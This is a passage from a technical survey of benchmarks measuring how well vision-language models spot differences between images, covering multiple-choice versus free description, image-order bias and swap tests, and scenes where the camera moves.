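| Something added or missing | 23.2% | 97.0% | 85.4% | 81% |
| Colour, size or other attribute | 35.9% | 92.0% | 83.6% | 74% |
| Action or pose | 50.0% | 98.0% | 84.9% | 70% |
| Image quality | 50.0% | 99.0% | 84.8% | 70% |
| State, such as peeled or cracked | 50.0% | 93.0% | 80.7% | 61% |
| Number of things | 48.9% | 97.0% | 79.9% | 61% |
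| Position | 36.6% | 95.0% | 59.9% | 37% |

GPT-5-thinking matched people on emotions and fell furthest behind on position. The order of events and the movement of the camera, the two types missing from the table, were also among the hardest for the models. The raw scores for state and for missing objects are less than five points apart, but correcting for guessing widens the gap to about 20 points because half the guesses about state would be right. State is the type closest to the drawer example. A judge asked whether a drawer is more closed than before has only two possible answers, so an accuracy of 80% is only 30 points better than guessing.

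The averages also combine kinds of pictures on which accuracy differed widely. When two drawings differed by one shape, GPT-5-thinking could tell which had more shapes 92.4% of the time. Its accuracy was 66.1% for photographs of fruit from which an image editor had removed one or more pieces, and 59.4% for buildings, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

Claude Sonnet 4's scores were as uneven as Grok's. Among 20 to 30 drawn shapes, it identified the one that had appeared or vanished in 93.5% of cases, slightly more often than GPT-5-thinking. But when one shape became a little brighter, darker, larger or smaller, Claude scored 35.0% and GPT-5-thinking scored 84.4%, with chance at 25%. A team that chose its judge by testing whether it detects missing objects could pick one that rarely detects changes in colour or size.

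All 12 models date from 2025 or earlier, so the gap of nearly 18 points between people and the best model may have narrowed since. VDIFF-BENCH includes newer models, but its questions are different, and its best score of 89.6% does not show that these models have caught up with people.

### Small changes in large photographs

In *DiCoBench*, Li and Peng (2026) compared people with models on harder pictures. They used an image editor to alter less than 5% of the area of each photograph, and the photographs averaged almost 1,900 pixels across. The model had to choose among four descriptions and a statement that no difference was visible.

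Li and Peng's test avoids the main flaw of VDIFF-BENCH. They made several edited copies of each photograph, and the wrong options for each copy describe the edits made to the others. Each description is therefore right for one copy and wrong for the rest, so a model can't find the answer from the wording alone.

Gemini-3-Pro, the best model, averaged 58.1%, against 98.3% for people. However, this average includes tasks in which the model must find what two unrelated photographs have in common. These are the results for the tasks about differences, where random guessing would give 20%:

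| What changed | People | Gemini-3-Pro | GPT-5 | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A small object appeared, vanished or became another | 98.9% | 89.5% | 54.7% | 51.6% |
| A small object moved | 98.0% | 82.0% | 48.0% | 40.0% |
| An object's colour, material or shape | 97.6% | 49.4% | 35.3% | 29.4% |
| A trace of an event, such as a crack or a footprint | 97.3% | 28.0% | 22.7% | 21.3% |

Gemini-3-Pro was strongest on objects that appeared, vanished or became something else, although the leading models did worst on appearances and disappearances in VDIFF-BENCH. So difficulty depends on more than the kind of change. The number of other objects, the image quality and the wrong answer choices probably matter too. DiCoBench has only 765 questions across eight tasks, so differences of a few points between models mean little.

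People needed time to do well on the test. Li and Peng asked eight doctoral students to take it with a limit of 30, 60 or 120 seconds, or with no limit. Accuracy rose towards 100% as the time allowed increased, and the students' lead over Gemini-3-Pro shrank under tight limits. Only two students worked under each condition, so the exact relationship between time and accuracy is uncertain. Still, the results mean that a human score of 98% reflects careful study, and a person who glances at two photographs before approving a robot's work may do much worse.

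When Li and Peng let Gemini-3-Pro and a Qwen3-VL model write a short description before answering, the models' most common error was overlooking the altered detail. Among the remaining errors, Gemini was more likely to invent a difference or similarity, and Qwen was more likely to describe something wrongly, such as the direction a dog was facing.

To find out why models miss details, Li and Peng cropped a tenth of the image pairs to the relevant area and tested Qwen3-VL-8B on them. Its accuracy rose considerably, which suggests that part of the difficulty is searching a large picture. Accuracy rose further when they enlarged the crops to the size of the original photographs. The crops already showed only the relevant area, so this extra gain suggests that the details had been too small to recognise. The sample also included tasks about shared features, so it is unclear how large the effect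 is for differences alone.

### How the size of a change affects accuracy

Kim and colleagues measured the effect of size and clutter more systematically, but with an older model, GPT-4o. They drew simple shapes on a plain background, varied two factors at a time and made 100 image pairs for each combination. Guessing would score 50% on questions about which picture has more shapes and 25% on all others.

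When one shape became brighter or darker, GPT-4o needed a shift of roughly 25% of the brightness scale to score above 70%. With a shift of 5%, it did little better than guessing. When a shape grew or shrank, its absolute size mattered more than the proportion by which it changed, and the model was reliable only when a large shape changed a lot. When a shape moved, the distance relative to its size mattered more than the distance in pixels, so a small shape that moved several times its own width was easier to spot than a large one that moved the same number of pixels.

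GPT-4o did much worse when the images contained more shapes. With four or fewer, it almost always identified the shape that had appeared or vanished, but its accuracy fell below 60% with more than 32. It still noticed large missing shapes more easily than small ones. When asked which picture had more shapes, it scored nearly 80% with five shapes and close to 60% with ten or more.

GPT-4o's accuracy also depended on colour. When Kim and colleagues changed a shape's hue but kept its brightness constant, the model did worse on green shapes than on red or blue ones, and its accuracy on magenta shapes was close to zero. Random guessing would be right a quarter of the time, so a score near zero means that the model consistently chose a wrong option, perhaps because it detected a change but misjudged its direction.

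The exact thresholds no longer apply to the best models. On the main test's drawings, where brightness changed by 5% to 10% or size by 15% to 20%, GPT-4o scored 31.3% and GPT-5-thinking scored 84.4%. But all the models in DiffSpot, which are newer than GPT-4o, still found large edits more often than small ones of the same kind.

### Describing the same pairs in words

Kim and colleagues also tested free description on the same kinds of images, so the two formats can be compared. For each of 1,200 pairs drawn at random from the test set, people wrote a short description of at least one difference. Ten models then briefly described the differences, and GPT-4o judged whether each answer matched the human description.

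GPT-5-thinking's answers matched in 43.0% of cases, compared with 77.8% on the multiple-choice questions. The other models ranged from 12.7% (Qwen2.5-VL-7B) to 38.1% (o3). All ten models scored at least 34 points lower when describing a difference than when choosing an answer.

Much of this gap comes from lucky guesses. Correcting for chance lowers GPT-4o's multiple-choice score to about 32%, not far above the 25.2% of its descriptions that matched. GPT-5-thinking's corrected score is 61%, which leaves a gap of 18 points. Across the ten models, the remaining gap ranges from 7 to 19 points.

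The matching rule may explain part of the remaining shortfall. Two video frames can differ in many ways, and the person who wrote the reference needed to mention only one. If the reference describes a man turning his head and the model correctly reports that a car has left, the answer does not match. Kim and colleagues do not measure how often a second person's description would match the first, so the highest score a careful observer could reach is unknown.

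### Why models choose well and list badly

VDIFF-BENCH and DiffSpot have three models in common, and the results look contradictory:

| Model | Choosing, in VDIFF-BENCH | Listing, in DiffSpot |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89.6% | 40.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 89.2% | 36.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 84.4% | 30.5% |

Guessing explains little of this gap of around 50 points. If the models knew that "no difference" was never right and guessed among the other three options whenever they were unsure, correcting for those guesses would lower their VDIFF-BENCH scores by only five to eight points. Errors by DiffSpot's grader are also far too rare to explain the gap.

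Scores depend heavily on the kind of change. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported the change in 87.0% of the DiffSpot pairs where an edit altered how items were spread along a row, close to its 88.6% on changes of position in VDIFF-BENCH. So using web pages or asking the model to list differences freely does not always lead to a low score. DiffSpot's average is low partly because it gives equal weight to hard properties such as line height and gradient direction, which have no counterpart in VDIFF-BENCH.

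Text allows a closer comparison, because both tests include edits as small as a single character. The three models scored between 86.0% and 92.8% on text in VDIFF-BENCH. The highest DiffSpot score that Zhang and colleagues cite for altered wording is 70.3%, by Claude Opus 4.7. If no other model did better, the gap is at least 15.7 points, much smaller than the overall gap. The format could explain the remaining gap, because the options in VDIFF-BENCH indicate which words to check. The images could also explain it, because a DiffSpot screenshot may contain hundreds of words, whereas VDIFF-BENCH uses mostly photographs of signs and other text in a scene.

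On DiffCap-Bench, which asks for free descriptions as DiffSpot does, Kimi K2.5 found 71.8% of the differences, about 35 points more than on DiffSpot. Its score on VDIFF-BENCH was another 17 points higher. This suggests that the images, the changes and the instructions explain more of the gap between DiffSpot and VDIFF-BENCH than the switch from listing differences to choosing among descriptions. The comparison is rough because DiffSpot and DiffCap-Bench use different instructions and scoring, and DiffCap-Bench and VDIFF-BENCH contain different mixes of pictures.

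DiCoBench also supports the conclusion that a list of options is of limited use when the model cannot make out the detail. Gemini-3-Pro, the predecessor of Gemini 3.1 Pro, could choose among ready-made descriptions on this benchmark but still got only about half of the questions about small changes of colour, material or shape right.

The format itself also helps the model somewhat, beyond the chance of a lucky guess. An option such as "the small bird near the top centre is missing" gives the model a place to look and a thing to look for, and Li and Peng's cropping experiment shows that knowing where to look helps. Partial knowledge can also be enough. A model that notices only that something about the sky has changed can reject two options about the ground, but in DiffSpot such a vague answer would count as a miss. The gap that remains in VLM-SubtleBench after the correction for chance is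 consistent with this, although the benchmark's strict matching rule exaggerates the effect.

Choosing and describing probably rely on some of the same ability. According to *VLMs Need Words* (2026), a small model, Qwen3VL-2B, described changes in the drawn scenes of CLEVR-Change better after training on multiple-choice questions about matching squiggles in two pictures. The improvement in its free descriptions suggests that the training taught it more than how to answer multiple-choice questions.

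The effect of the instructions is the hardest to isolate. DiffSpot's instructions warned against guessing, which discouraged models from reporting a difference when they had only weak evidence for it. Wan and colleagues told the models to pick a real difference, so a model with the same weak evidence would use it to choose an answer.

Which score is relevant to a working judge depends on the question it has to answer. "Did the drawer close?" names the object and the change, as a multiple-choice question tends to, so the VDIFF-BENCH scores are the better guide to whether the judge will notice a real change. They don't show how often it will report that the drawer closed when it did not. A program that checks a web page for any unintended edit isn't told what to look for, so DiffSpot is closer to its task.

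A direct test would turn DiffSpot's pairs into multiple-choice questions. The record of each edit supplies the right answer, and other edits to the same page could supply the wrong ones, as in DiCoBench. Because the images, changes and models would stay the same, any rise in scores beyond what chance explains would come from the options or the instructions. Running both formats with the same warning against guessing would separate the two effects.

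## Tests that swap or reorder the images

A model may pick the right description of two photographs only because of the order in which it saw the photographs. Researchers check for this by showing them again in a different order. Whether the answer should change depends on the question.

Swapping two images should change the answers to some questions but not others. If the question is whether two photographs show a drawer in the same position, the answer should stay the same. The answer should reverse if the question is "In which picture is the drawer further open, the first or the second?" or "Did the drawer open or close between the first picture and the second?"

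Researchers swap or reorder the images and count how often a model's answer changes when it should stay the same, or stays the same when it should reverse. Neither count measures accuracy. For example, a model that always answers "no difference" makes no errors on the first count, however many real changes it misses.

Order bias is a tendency to answer based on which image comes first rather than what the images show. Position bias is the broader tendency to use images or answer options unevenly depending on where they appear in the input.

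A swap can also produce an impossible sequence. If the original photographs show a cook cracking an egg, the swapped ones show a broken egg becoming whole, and a model may avoid the correct description because this never happens. Drawers and light switches make a fairer test because drawers can be opened or closed and lights can be turned on or off.

### Shuffling images when the answer should stay the same

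In *Identifying and Mitigating Position Bias of Multi-image Vision-Language Models*, Tian, Zou and colleagues (2025) took questions from the existing tests BLINK, Mantis-Eval, MuirBench and MIRB. They chose tasks in which the order of the images should not matter, such as spotting differences or matching attributes, and left out tasks such as video understanding. They ran each test several times, shuffling the images each time, and recorded the lowest, highest and average accuracy. They also compared the best and worst runs question by question and counted the conflicting answers.

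Measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the problem. Idefics2, an open-weight model, had an accuracy on the BLINK questions that ranged only from 43.3% to 48.7%, but its answers in the best and worst runs conflicted on 41.6% of the questions. Its accuracy changed little because shuffling made some right answers wrong and nearly as many wrong answers right. GPT-4o, then a leading proprietary model, gave conflicting answers to around 25% of the questions.

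The team also tested which image positions led to errors. They gave the model 5, 10, 15 or 20 photographs and one question, such as how many cats each photograph contained, and the model had to list a separate answer for each photograph. The team made 1,000 sets of each size and showed the model every set in five orders.

Open-weight models did best on the last images. With 10 photographs, OpenFlamingo's accuracy was 51.8% on the first and 59.7% on the last. With 20, it was 36.8% on the first and 50.2% on the last. Random guessing would have scored 34.5%, so the model got almost no information from the first photograph. GPT-4o did better on images at the beginning and end than on those in the middle. *Order Matters* (Tan, Chu and colleagues, 2024) had also found that models favour the beginning and end of the input.

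A pair has no middle, so the preference for later images is the pattern more likely to affect a comparison of "before" and "after". The experiment did not include pairs, but this preference is probably weaker for two images than for 20, because the gap grew with the size of the set.

Tian and colleagues attribute the uneven accuracy across positions to the rule that tokens can draw only on earlier ones, so the first image cannot draw on any of the others. They tested this with two other rules, one in which no image could draw on any other and one in which every image could draw on all the rest. Both changes made accuracy more even across positions but also lowered it, probably because the models had not been trained with these rules. The drop makes the result harder to interpret, since a model that does badly at every position also has even accuracy.

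Their remedy, SoFt Attention (SoFA), mixes the usual rule with the two-way version. A mask controls which image tokens can draw on which others, and SoFA replaces it with

M = (1 − σ) × M(one-way) + σ × M(two-way).

At σ = 0 the model is unchanged, and at σ = 1 information flows freely between images in both directions. The team applied the mixture in every second layer and chose σ using 32 examples per task, without retraining the model. On the BLINK questions, SoFA cut Idefics2's conflicting answers from 41.6% to 12.4% and raised its average accuracy from 46.9% to 48.6%. Because accuracy rose while conflicts fell, this result is better evidence for the proposed cause than the results of the two cruder changes.

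The best value of σ depended on the task. Among the values tried, 0.75 gave the highest average accuracy on NLVR2, which uses pairs of photographs whose order rarely matters. On MVBench, a video test, the best value was 0.25. A model that judges before-and-after photographs needs to know their order, so a high σ might make it worse at telling opening from closing. SoFA also requires access to the model's internals, which users of closed models don't have.

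### How much order matters to models from 2026

All the models in that study date from 2024 or earlier. Paruchuri, Koyejo and Adeli (2026), in *Same Evidence, Different Answer*, tested 18 models that were in service in May 2026. They showed each set of images in up to six orders and recorded the share of questions on which a model's answer changed at least once. These are the results for nine of the models:

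| Model | Questions with a changed answer |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 13% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% |
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 18% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 21% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-27B | 26% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-VL-2B | 58% |
| Average of all 18 models | 24% |

The best current models are probably steadier than GPT-4o was. GPT-4o's 25% came from comparing only two runs, whereas an answer has more chances to change across six orders. But the two studies used different questions, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

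Paruchuri and colleagues first removed every question that refers to an image by its position, because reordering the images can change the right answer. This eliminated 52 of the 70 questions from Mantis-Eval. Tian and colleagues had kept all of Mantis-Eval because they judged that most of its questions do not depend on order, so some of the conflicting answers they counted there may have been correct. Their conclusion does not depend on that test, however, because the five open-weight models they studied most closely gave conflicting answers to between 25% and 42% of the questions on the other three.

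A model can change its answer even when the input is identical, so some changes are not caused by image order. To measure this, Paruchuri and colleagues sent the two Gemini models the same images in the same order six times. On MedFrameQA, a set of medical questions with two to five images each, Gemini 3.1 Pro changed its answer on 3% of the questions when the order stayed the same and on 10% when it varied. Gemini 3 Flash did so on 10% and 14%. Order clearly affects Pro, but most of Flash's changes may be random. With only 195 questions, even Flash's four-point difference could be due to chance.

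The other 16 models had no such control in the main experiment. The Anthropic and OpenAI software does not accept the temperature setting that reduces randomness, so the rates for those models may include more random changes than Gemini's. Of the 213 questions left after the screening, 195 come from MedFrameQA, so rates for photographs of kitchens or screenshots of web pages could be quite different.

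The team also reordered text passages, documents, answer options and mixtures of text and images. Across all five kinds of reordering, more capable models changed their answers less often, with a rank correlation of −0.95. The pattern was weaker when only images were reordered, where the small Kimi-VL changed its answers less often than Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. A consistent model may still give the same wrong answer in every order.

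Other parts of the prompt can have the same effect. In *Do Multimodal LLMs Understand Order?*, Wei, Liao and colleagues (2026) found that the answers of 14 models depended on the order of the answer options and on the order of text and image. In *Where the Image Sits*, Zhang (2026) tested seven small open-weight models and found that moving the image from before the text to after it changed 41.0% of their decisions. A swap test should therefore keep the rest of the prompt fixed.

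### STATUS Bench and answers that must agree

In *STATUS Bench*, Ukai, Kurita and Inoue (2025) tested whether a model's answers about the same two pictures are consistent with each other. They hand-picked 404 pairs of frames from first-person videos of everyday activities. In each pair, an object changes state, such as from "a slightly opened door" to "a fully opened door". Annotators described both states and the change between them.

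The model answers five questions about each pair:

- It sees each picture alone and chooses which of the two state descriptions fits (two questions).
- It sees both pictures, labelled A and B, and chooses the one that fits a given description, first for one state and then for the other (two questions).
- It sees both pictures and chooses the description of the change (one question).

The usual score for such a test is the average accuracy on the three tasks. GPT-4o scored 65.68% on this measure, where guessing would give 50%. The strict score counts a pair only if all five answers are right, and on it GPT-4o fell to 10.89%. Gemini 2.0 Flash fell from 58.79% to 6.19%, and Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the best of the open-weight models before any extra training, fell from 53.63% to 5.45%. Four of the questions have two options and the one about the change has four, so guessing would give a strict score of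 0.5⁴ × 0.25, or 1.56%. Four of the six open-weight models scored less than that.

Any score falls when five answers have to be right at once, so the drop alone doesn't prove that the answers conflict. Judging by GPT-4o's accuracy on its weakest task, a model that fully understood some pairs and guessed on the rest would get all five answers right for at least 23% of the pairs. If the five answers were unrelated, the expected figure would be 9.5%, the product of GPT-4o's scores. GPT-4o got all five right for 10.89% of the pairs, which is much closer to 9.5%, so whether it got one answer right was only weakly related to whether it got the others right.

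The questions in which the model chooses a picture are close to a swap test. The pictures stay in place and the description changes to its opposite, so the model's answer should switch from one picture to the other. The published scores are enough to calculate how often it did, because a model that is right for only one of the two descriptions must have picked the same picture both times.

| Model | Right for both descriptions | Same picture both times | Wrong for both |
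|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 50.5% | 42.1% | 7.4% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 32.7% | 56.4% | 10.9% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 31.2% | 57.7% | 11.1% |
| NVILA-8B | 0.7% | 99.0% | 0.2% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 50.0% | 25.0% |

NVILA picked the same picture for "open" and "closed" in 400 of the 404 pairs. This nearly fixed answer gave it an ordinary accuracy of 50.25% on the task, about the same as random guessing. Ukai and colleagues report that giving the same letter twice accounts for 92.67% of the incorrect predictions on the tasks about states.

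A model can repeat a letter without having a preference for that letter or position. When GPT-4o was given the pictures one at a time, it chose the same description for both in 63% of pairs. A preference for one letter could explain this, but GPT-4o may also have classified both a slightly open door and a fully open one as "fully opened".

The model's probabilities support this second explanation for at least some of the errors. When the model gave both pictures the same letter, Ukai and colleagues kept that letter for the picture where it had the higher probability and gave the other picture the other letter. Both answers were then right for 73.76% of the pairs, compared with Qwen2.5-VL's original score of 18.32% on this task. Because the correction uses the fact that the two states differ, guessing would get both right half the time. The corrected score is well above that, so the probabilities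 contained information about the state that the answers did not show.

GPT-4o also did better when the change was larger, getting all five answers right for 15.79% of the pairs with significant differences and 3.18% of those with slight ones. It did better on changes in position, such as open and closed (17.39%), than on changes in function, such as on and off (5.61%). The models are now old, so these scores don't show how well current ones perform, but the method would work just as well on newer models.

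In the question about the change, STATUS Bench shows the model each pair of pictures only once, in the order the events happened. A model that tends to choose the description that sounds like a normal action could therefore score higher.

### Telling which picture came first

In some tests, the model has to work out the order from the pictures. In VLM-SubtleBench, Kim and colleagues asked which of two video frames came first. The best model scored 60.4% and people scored 93%, where guessing would give 50%. Corrected for guessing, those scores are about 21% for the model and 86% for people. In *Burn After Reading*, Song, Du and colleagues tested 38 models on the order of events in image sequences and also found a substantial gap between people and models.

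A model that judges a robot's work from photographs has an easier task than putting frames in order, because the program can label which photograph came first. A model that scores low on frame order may therefore still work as a judge, but it can't be relied on to detect when the program has sent the photographs in the wrong order.

*CompareBench* (Cai, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested time order by putting four historical scenes into one large image and asking which was the earliest. GPT-5 scored 74%, o3-pro 72% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 64%, while people scored 30%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing. On the benchmark's other three tasks, people scored 98% or 99%.

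Cai and colleagues list temporal ordering among the tasks on which even the strongest models consistently fail, but GPT-5 scores far above humans on it. They attribute this to the historical knowledge that the questions require. A model can date a treaty or a battle from what it learned in training, so its score doesn't show whether it can tell which of two photographs of a drawer was taken first. The test has only 100 questions. It also doesn't test how a model handles separate images, because it presents all four scenes as a single image.

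### The arithmetic of a swap test

Suppose a model sees 100 pairs of drawer photographs, each pair once in each order, and has to say whether the drawer is closed further in the first picture or the second. It is right in both orders for 30 pairs, wrong in both for 10, and right in only one for 60.

| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy averaged over both orders | (30 × 2 + 60) / 200 | 60% |
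| Pairs that are right in both orders | 30 / 100 | 30% |
| Pairs with consistent answers | (30 + 10) / 100 | 40% |
| Accuracy on the consistent pairs | 30 / 40 | 75% |

When the two photographs in each pair are swapped, this model names the same position both times for 60 pairs. A model that guessed at random would do this for about 50 pairs, and would reach 60 or more only about 3% of the time. The result therefore suggests that the model prefers one position on at least some pairs. Its accuracy of 60% would not reveal this preference, because a model that is slightly better than guessing on every pair could have the same accuracy.

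Keeping only the consistent answers raises accuracy to 75% but leaves 60 pairs without a verdict. The gain can be much smaller in practice. When Paruchuri and colleagues kept only the answers on which two runs of a Gemini model agreed, average accuracy across a mix of text and image tasks rose from 62.9% to 64.8%, and about 20% of the questions went unanswered. Most errors were the same in both runs, so checking for agreement could not catch them.

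A program that always shows the "before" photograph first never collects the second set of answers. Suppose that the robot closed the drawer in all 100 pairs, so the right answer is "second" whenever "before" comes first. The model's score then depends on which position it prefers in the 60 inconsistent pairs:

| Answer on the 60 inconsistent pairs | Accuracy with "before" first | Accuracy with "after" first | Average |
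|---|---|---|---|
| Always "second" | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| Always "first" | 30% | 90% | 60% |
| "First" for 30, "second" for 30 | 60% | 60% | 60% |

In the first row, two-thirds of the correct answers come from the judge's tendency to output "second", so the 90% accuracy could mislead the developers into thinking they had a good judge.

Two photographs of a robot closing a drawer, shown in reverse order, look like the robot opening the drawer instead of closing it. If the judge treats real failures of this kind as it treats the swapped pairs, it will be right about only 30 out of 100 and will report that the drawer closed in the other 70. Developers can't detect this habit with test photographs that show only successes, always in the same order, but they could detect it by swapping the photographs or including real failures.

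Labeling the photographs "before" and "after" allows a further check. If the program sends the "after" photograph first but keeps its label, the verdict should stay the same, because the labels still describe the same event. If the program also swaps the labels, so that the "after" photograph becomes the "before" one, the verdict should reverse. A model whose verdict changes when only the order changes is following the order of the images instead of their labels.

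Neither check covers the case where the drawer never moved. The two photographs match in either order, so a judge that must answer "first" or "second" has no correct answer. Even with "neither" as an option, a judge that wrongly reports a closed drawer in both orders would look consistent.

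## Tests in which the camera moves but the scene may not

In DiffSpot and other tests made by editing an image, the viewpoint never changes, so every difference between the two pictures comes from the edit. A model comparing images in practice often can't assume a fixed viewpoint, because a robot may carry the camera on its arm or a person may take the second photograph from a step to the left. The model then has to work out whether each difference comes from a change in the scene or from the camera's movement.

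### One formula for two causes

Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Same Space or Not*, use a formula for this that, for a single picture, reads

I = R(S, c).

S is the scene, meaning the objects, where they are and what they look like. The variable c describes the camera's position, direction and lens. R is the process that produces the image I from S and c, using rendering software in a simulated room and optics in a real one. A fuller version would list the lighting separately.

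If both pictures come from the same camera position under the same light, a difference between them means that the scene changed, which is why subtracting pixels worked on surveillance footage. If the camera may have moved, a difference alone doesn't prove that the scene changed. The scene must have changed if no single scene could have produced both pictures, each from its own camera position. Otherwise, the scene may be the same, or something may have changed in a spot visible in only one picture.

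A vision-language model cannot tell from one object alone whether the camera or the object moved. In the standard geometric model of a camera, moving the camera sideways by a distance t shifts an object at distance Z by f × t / Z pixels in the picture, where f is the focal length in pixels. Suppose that f is 1,000 and a mug stands 2 metres away. The mug shifts 20 pixels to the left if the camera slips 4 centimetres to the right, and also if someone pushes the mug 4 centimetres to the left. A wall 4 metres away shifts 10 pixels in the first case and stays where it is in the second. So the vision-language model has to compare the mug with other things in the room, and it needs a rough estimate of how far away they are.

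### How a moved camera imitates a change

Moving the camera can make an object seem to vanish, because the object now lies outside the frame or behind something else. It can also bring new objects into view, as if someone had added them. An object in both pictures may look different because it was photographed from another side, so a chair that nobody touched may seem to have turned.

In one of Cao and colleagues' examples, a basketball is missing from two of four pictures of the same room. One of the two shows an empty spot where the ball should be. Only that picture is evidence that someone removed the ball, because the spot is out of view in the other.

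A model can avoid most mistakes about objects that seem to appear or vanish by checking whether the relevant spot is visible in both images. That check does not help with the chair, which is visible in both. The model has to work out how the chair would look from the new camera position if it had not been turned, then compare that with the second image.

### Camera-only controls in CLEVR-Change

For each "before" picture in the 2019 dataset CLEVR-Change, Park and colleagues rendered two "after" pictures. In one, they moved the camera and sometimes changed the lighting, but left the objects as they were. In the other, they also recoloured, retextured, added, removed or moved an object. The first kind of pair counts as "no change", but it is harder than DiffSpot's pairs of identical screenshots because the two pictures still differ.

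The team compared two simple captioning models, one that subtracts pixels and one that subtracts features. For colour changes, the pixel model scored 4.2 on CIDEr, another measure of word overlap, and the feature model scored 44.5.

Park and colleagues' full model, DUDA, described 73% of the texture changes as texture changes, but only 45% of the moves as moves. Its usual mistake was to take a real change for a change in viewpoint, and it made this mistake most often with moves. The researchers think moves were hardest because the model has to relate an object to all the others to detect that it moved, whereas a new colour stands out more. DUDA also described some moved objects as added or removed, perhaps because it found the object in one picture and failed to match it in the other.

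DUDA and the simpler models did worse the further the camera had shifted. In some pairs, the camera moved so far that the changed object left the frame. The answer key still lists the change, but the pictures may not fully show it, so no model could reliably get such a pair right.

DUDA probably favors "no change" because that was the right answer for half of its training pairs, which made it a sensible guess whenever the model could not match the objects. A general-purpose VLM has not had this training, so there is no reason to expect the same preference.

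### Four views of one room

Cao and colleagues published their benchmark in October 2026. Each of its 1,000 questions consists of four pictures of a room, taken from different positions. Three show the same scene, and the team edited the scene before rendering the fourth, for example by turning a chair. The model has to pick the picture that does not fit and explain why, without being told which object to check.

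The team used four pictures because a model that sees only two conflicting ones cannot tell which differs from the original scene. With more views, it can check where the chair stands in most of them.

Reviewers checked every question before any model received it. The edited picture and at least two of the others had to show the evidence clearly. If the edit removed an object, the edited picture had to show where the object had been. A reviewer who was new to the question then answered it from the four pictures alone, and the team rejected any that proved ambiguous. The final set came from more than 10,000 candidates.

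Ten people who had not worked on the questions answered 100 each and got 83.3% right. GPT-6 Astra Pro, the best of six models, got 39.7%. The other five scored below the 25% expected from random guessing: GPT-5.6 Sol Pro (24.2%), Gemini 3.5 Flash (20.6%), Claude Fable 5 (19.3%), Gemini 3.6 Flash (18.7%) and Grok 4.5 (14.3%).

| Edit to the scene | Questions | People | GPT-6 Astra Pro | Astra Pro, with a valid explanation | Best of the other five models |
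|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two objects swapped places | 101 | 97.0% | 92.1% | 85.1% | 58.4% |
| An object replaced, recoloured or retextured | 101 | 97.0% | 83.2% | 78.2% | 56.4% |
| The whole room mirrored | 101 | 95.0% | 64.4% | 56.4% | 24.8% |
| An object removed | 101 | 98.0% | 61.4% | 57.4% | 42.6% |
| An object moved | 250 | 71.6% | 27.2% | 20.4% | 16.0% |
| An object rotated | 346 | 76.0% | 7.2% | 5.2% | 9.5% |
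| All questions | 1,000 | 83.3% | 39.7% | 34.9% | 24.2% |

Astra Pro's accuracy ranged from 92.08% on swapped objects to 7.23% on rotated ones. A model can find a swap by listing which object is in each place. Rotating a chair changes only its angle to the rest of the room, so the list stays the same.

Moves and rotations make up almost 60% of the questions. Astra Pro got 16% of these right and 75% of the others, for an overall score of 39.7%. If the six types of edit had equal weight, it would score about 56% and people about 89%, so the overall score reflects this mix of edits rather than a general ability to compare views. Moves and rotations were also the hardest for people, who got about a quarter of them wrong.

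Because some correct choices came with wrong reasons, Cao and colleagues also calculated a stricter score, which counts a correct choice only if its explanation names a real discrepancy that justifies it. Ten reviewers, each a separate run of Claude Opus 5, screened the explanations, and a person made the final decision on every one. Astra Pro's score was 39.7% for choices alone and 34.9% with the stricter scoring. Across the six models, 404 of the 1,368 correct choices (30%) lacked a valid explanation. Some of the invalid explanations described changes that had not happened, and others were too vague.

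Scoring only a model's choice of picture can be misleading. Gemini 3.5 Flash picked the right picture for 33 of the 346 rotations, more than any other model, but only four of its 33 explanations were valid. Astra Pro picked the right picture less often but gave 18 valid explanations.

### Why scores fall below chance

Astra Pro answered 7% of the 346 rotation questions correctly. That is far too low to be explained by chance, so something led it to choose the wrong picture.

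The likely cause is that Cao and colleagues often included a distractor, an unedited picture in which the new viewpoint makes the scene look changed. An object might be missing because it is out of frame, or a chair that hasn't been turned might look turned from the new angle. A model that mistakes such an effect for an edit will consistently pick the distractor.

While developing the benchmark, the team compared the models' errors with and without distractors on 100 questions. Without distractors, the errors were spread roughly evenly over the three unedited pictures. With distractors, the distractor's share of the errors was more than 30 percentage points higher than the share of either other unedited picture, so it accounted for over half of the errors.

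A test with simpler programs supports the same conclusion. Cao and colleagues used 17 image encoders to convert each picture to a vector, then had a program pick the picture least similar to the other three. This method was correct 16.9% to 21.7% of the time, so the picture that looks most different is usually not the edited one. On rotations, all six VLMs scored below the worst encoder's 11.8%, so they were probably not reacting only to overall appearance. They may have compared individual objects, noticed that one seemed to have turned, and failed to account for the camera's movement.

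These errors differ from DUDA's, which were mostly missed changes. A VLM that picks an unedited picture and points to a change in it is reporting a change that did not happen. The format partly forces this mistake, because every question includes an edited picture and the models could not answer that all four showed the same scene. The benchmark therefore does not provide a false-alarm rate.

### What a clear reference view adds

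If the models could not recognise the edits at all, better viewpoints would not help them. Cao and colleagues tested this on the same 100 development questions by replacing the distractor with a clear frontal view of the unedited scene. They left the edited picture and the other two pictures unchanged.

Scores rose sharply. Astra Pro got every removal and swap right, and almost every change of detail. Four of the other five models reached at least 80% on each of these three kinds of edit, and the fifth, Grok 4.5, at least doubled its scores. On moves, every model at least doubled its score, with Astra Pro rising from below 30% to above 60%.

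The models could recognise the same edits once they had a direct reference, so they failed earlier on these questions because they could not combine less convenient views, not because the edits were too small or strange to recognise. Moves are a partial exception, since even Astra Pro still got many of them wrong with the frontal view.

The replacement removed a misleading picture and added a helpful one, so the result does not show how much each change contributed. The team also left out rotations and mirrored rooms, so it is unknown whether a frontal view would help models with the kind of edit on which they do worst.

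The result is a good reason for anyone using a model as a judge to take both photographs from the same fixed position with a clear view of the object, though a robot's cameras don't always offer one. In further experiments by Cao and colleagues, instructions, exact camera data, 3D reconstruction and extra training also raised scores, but no model reached the human level.

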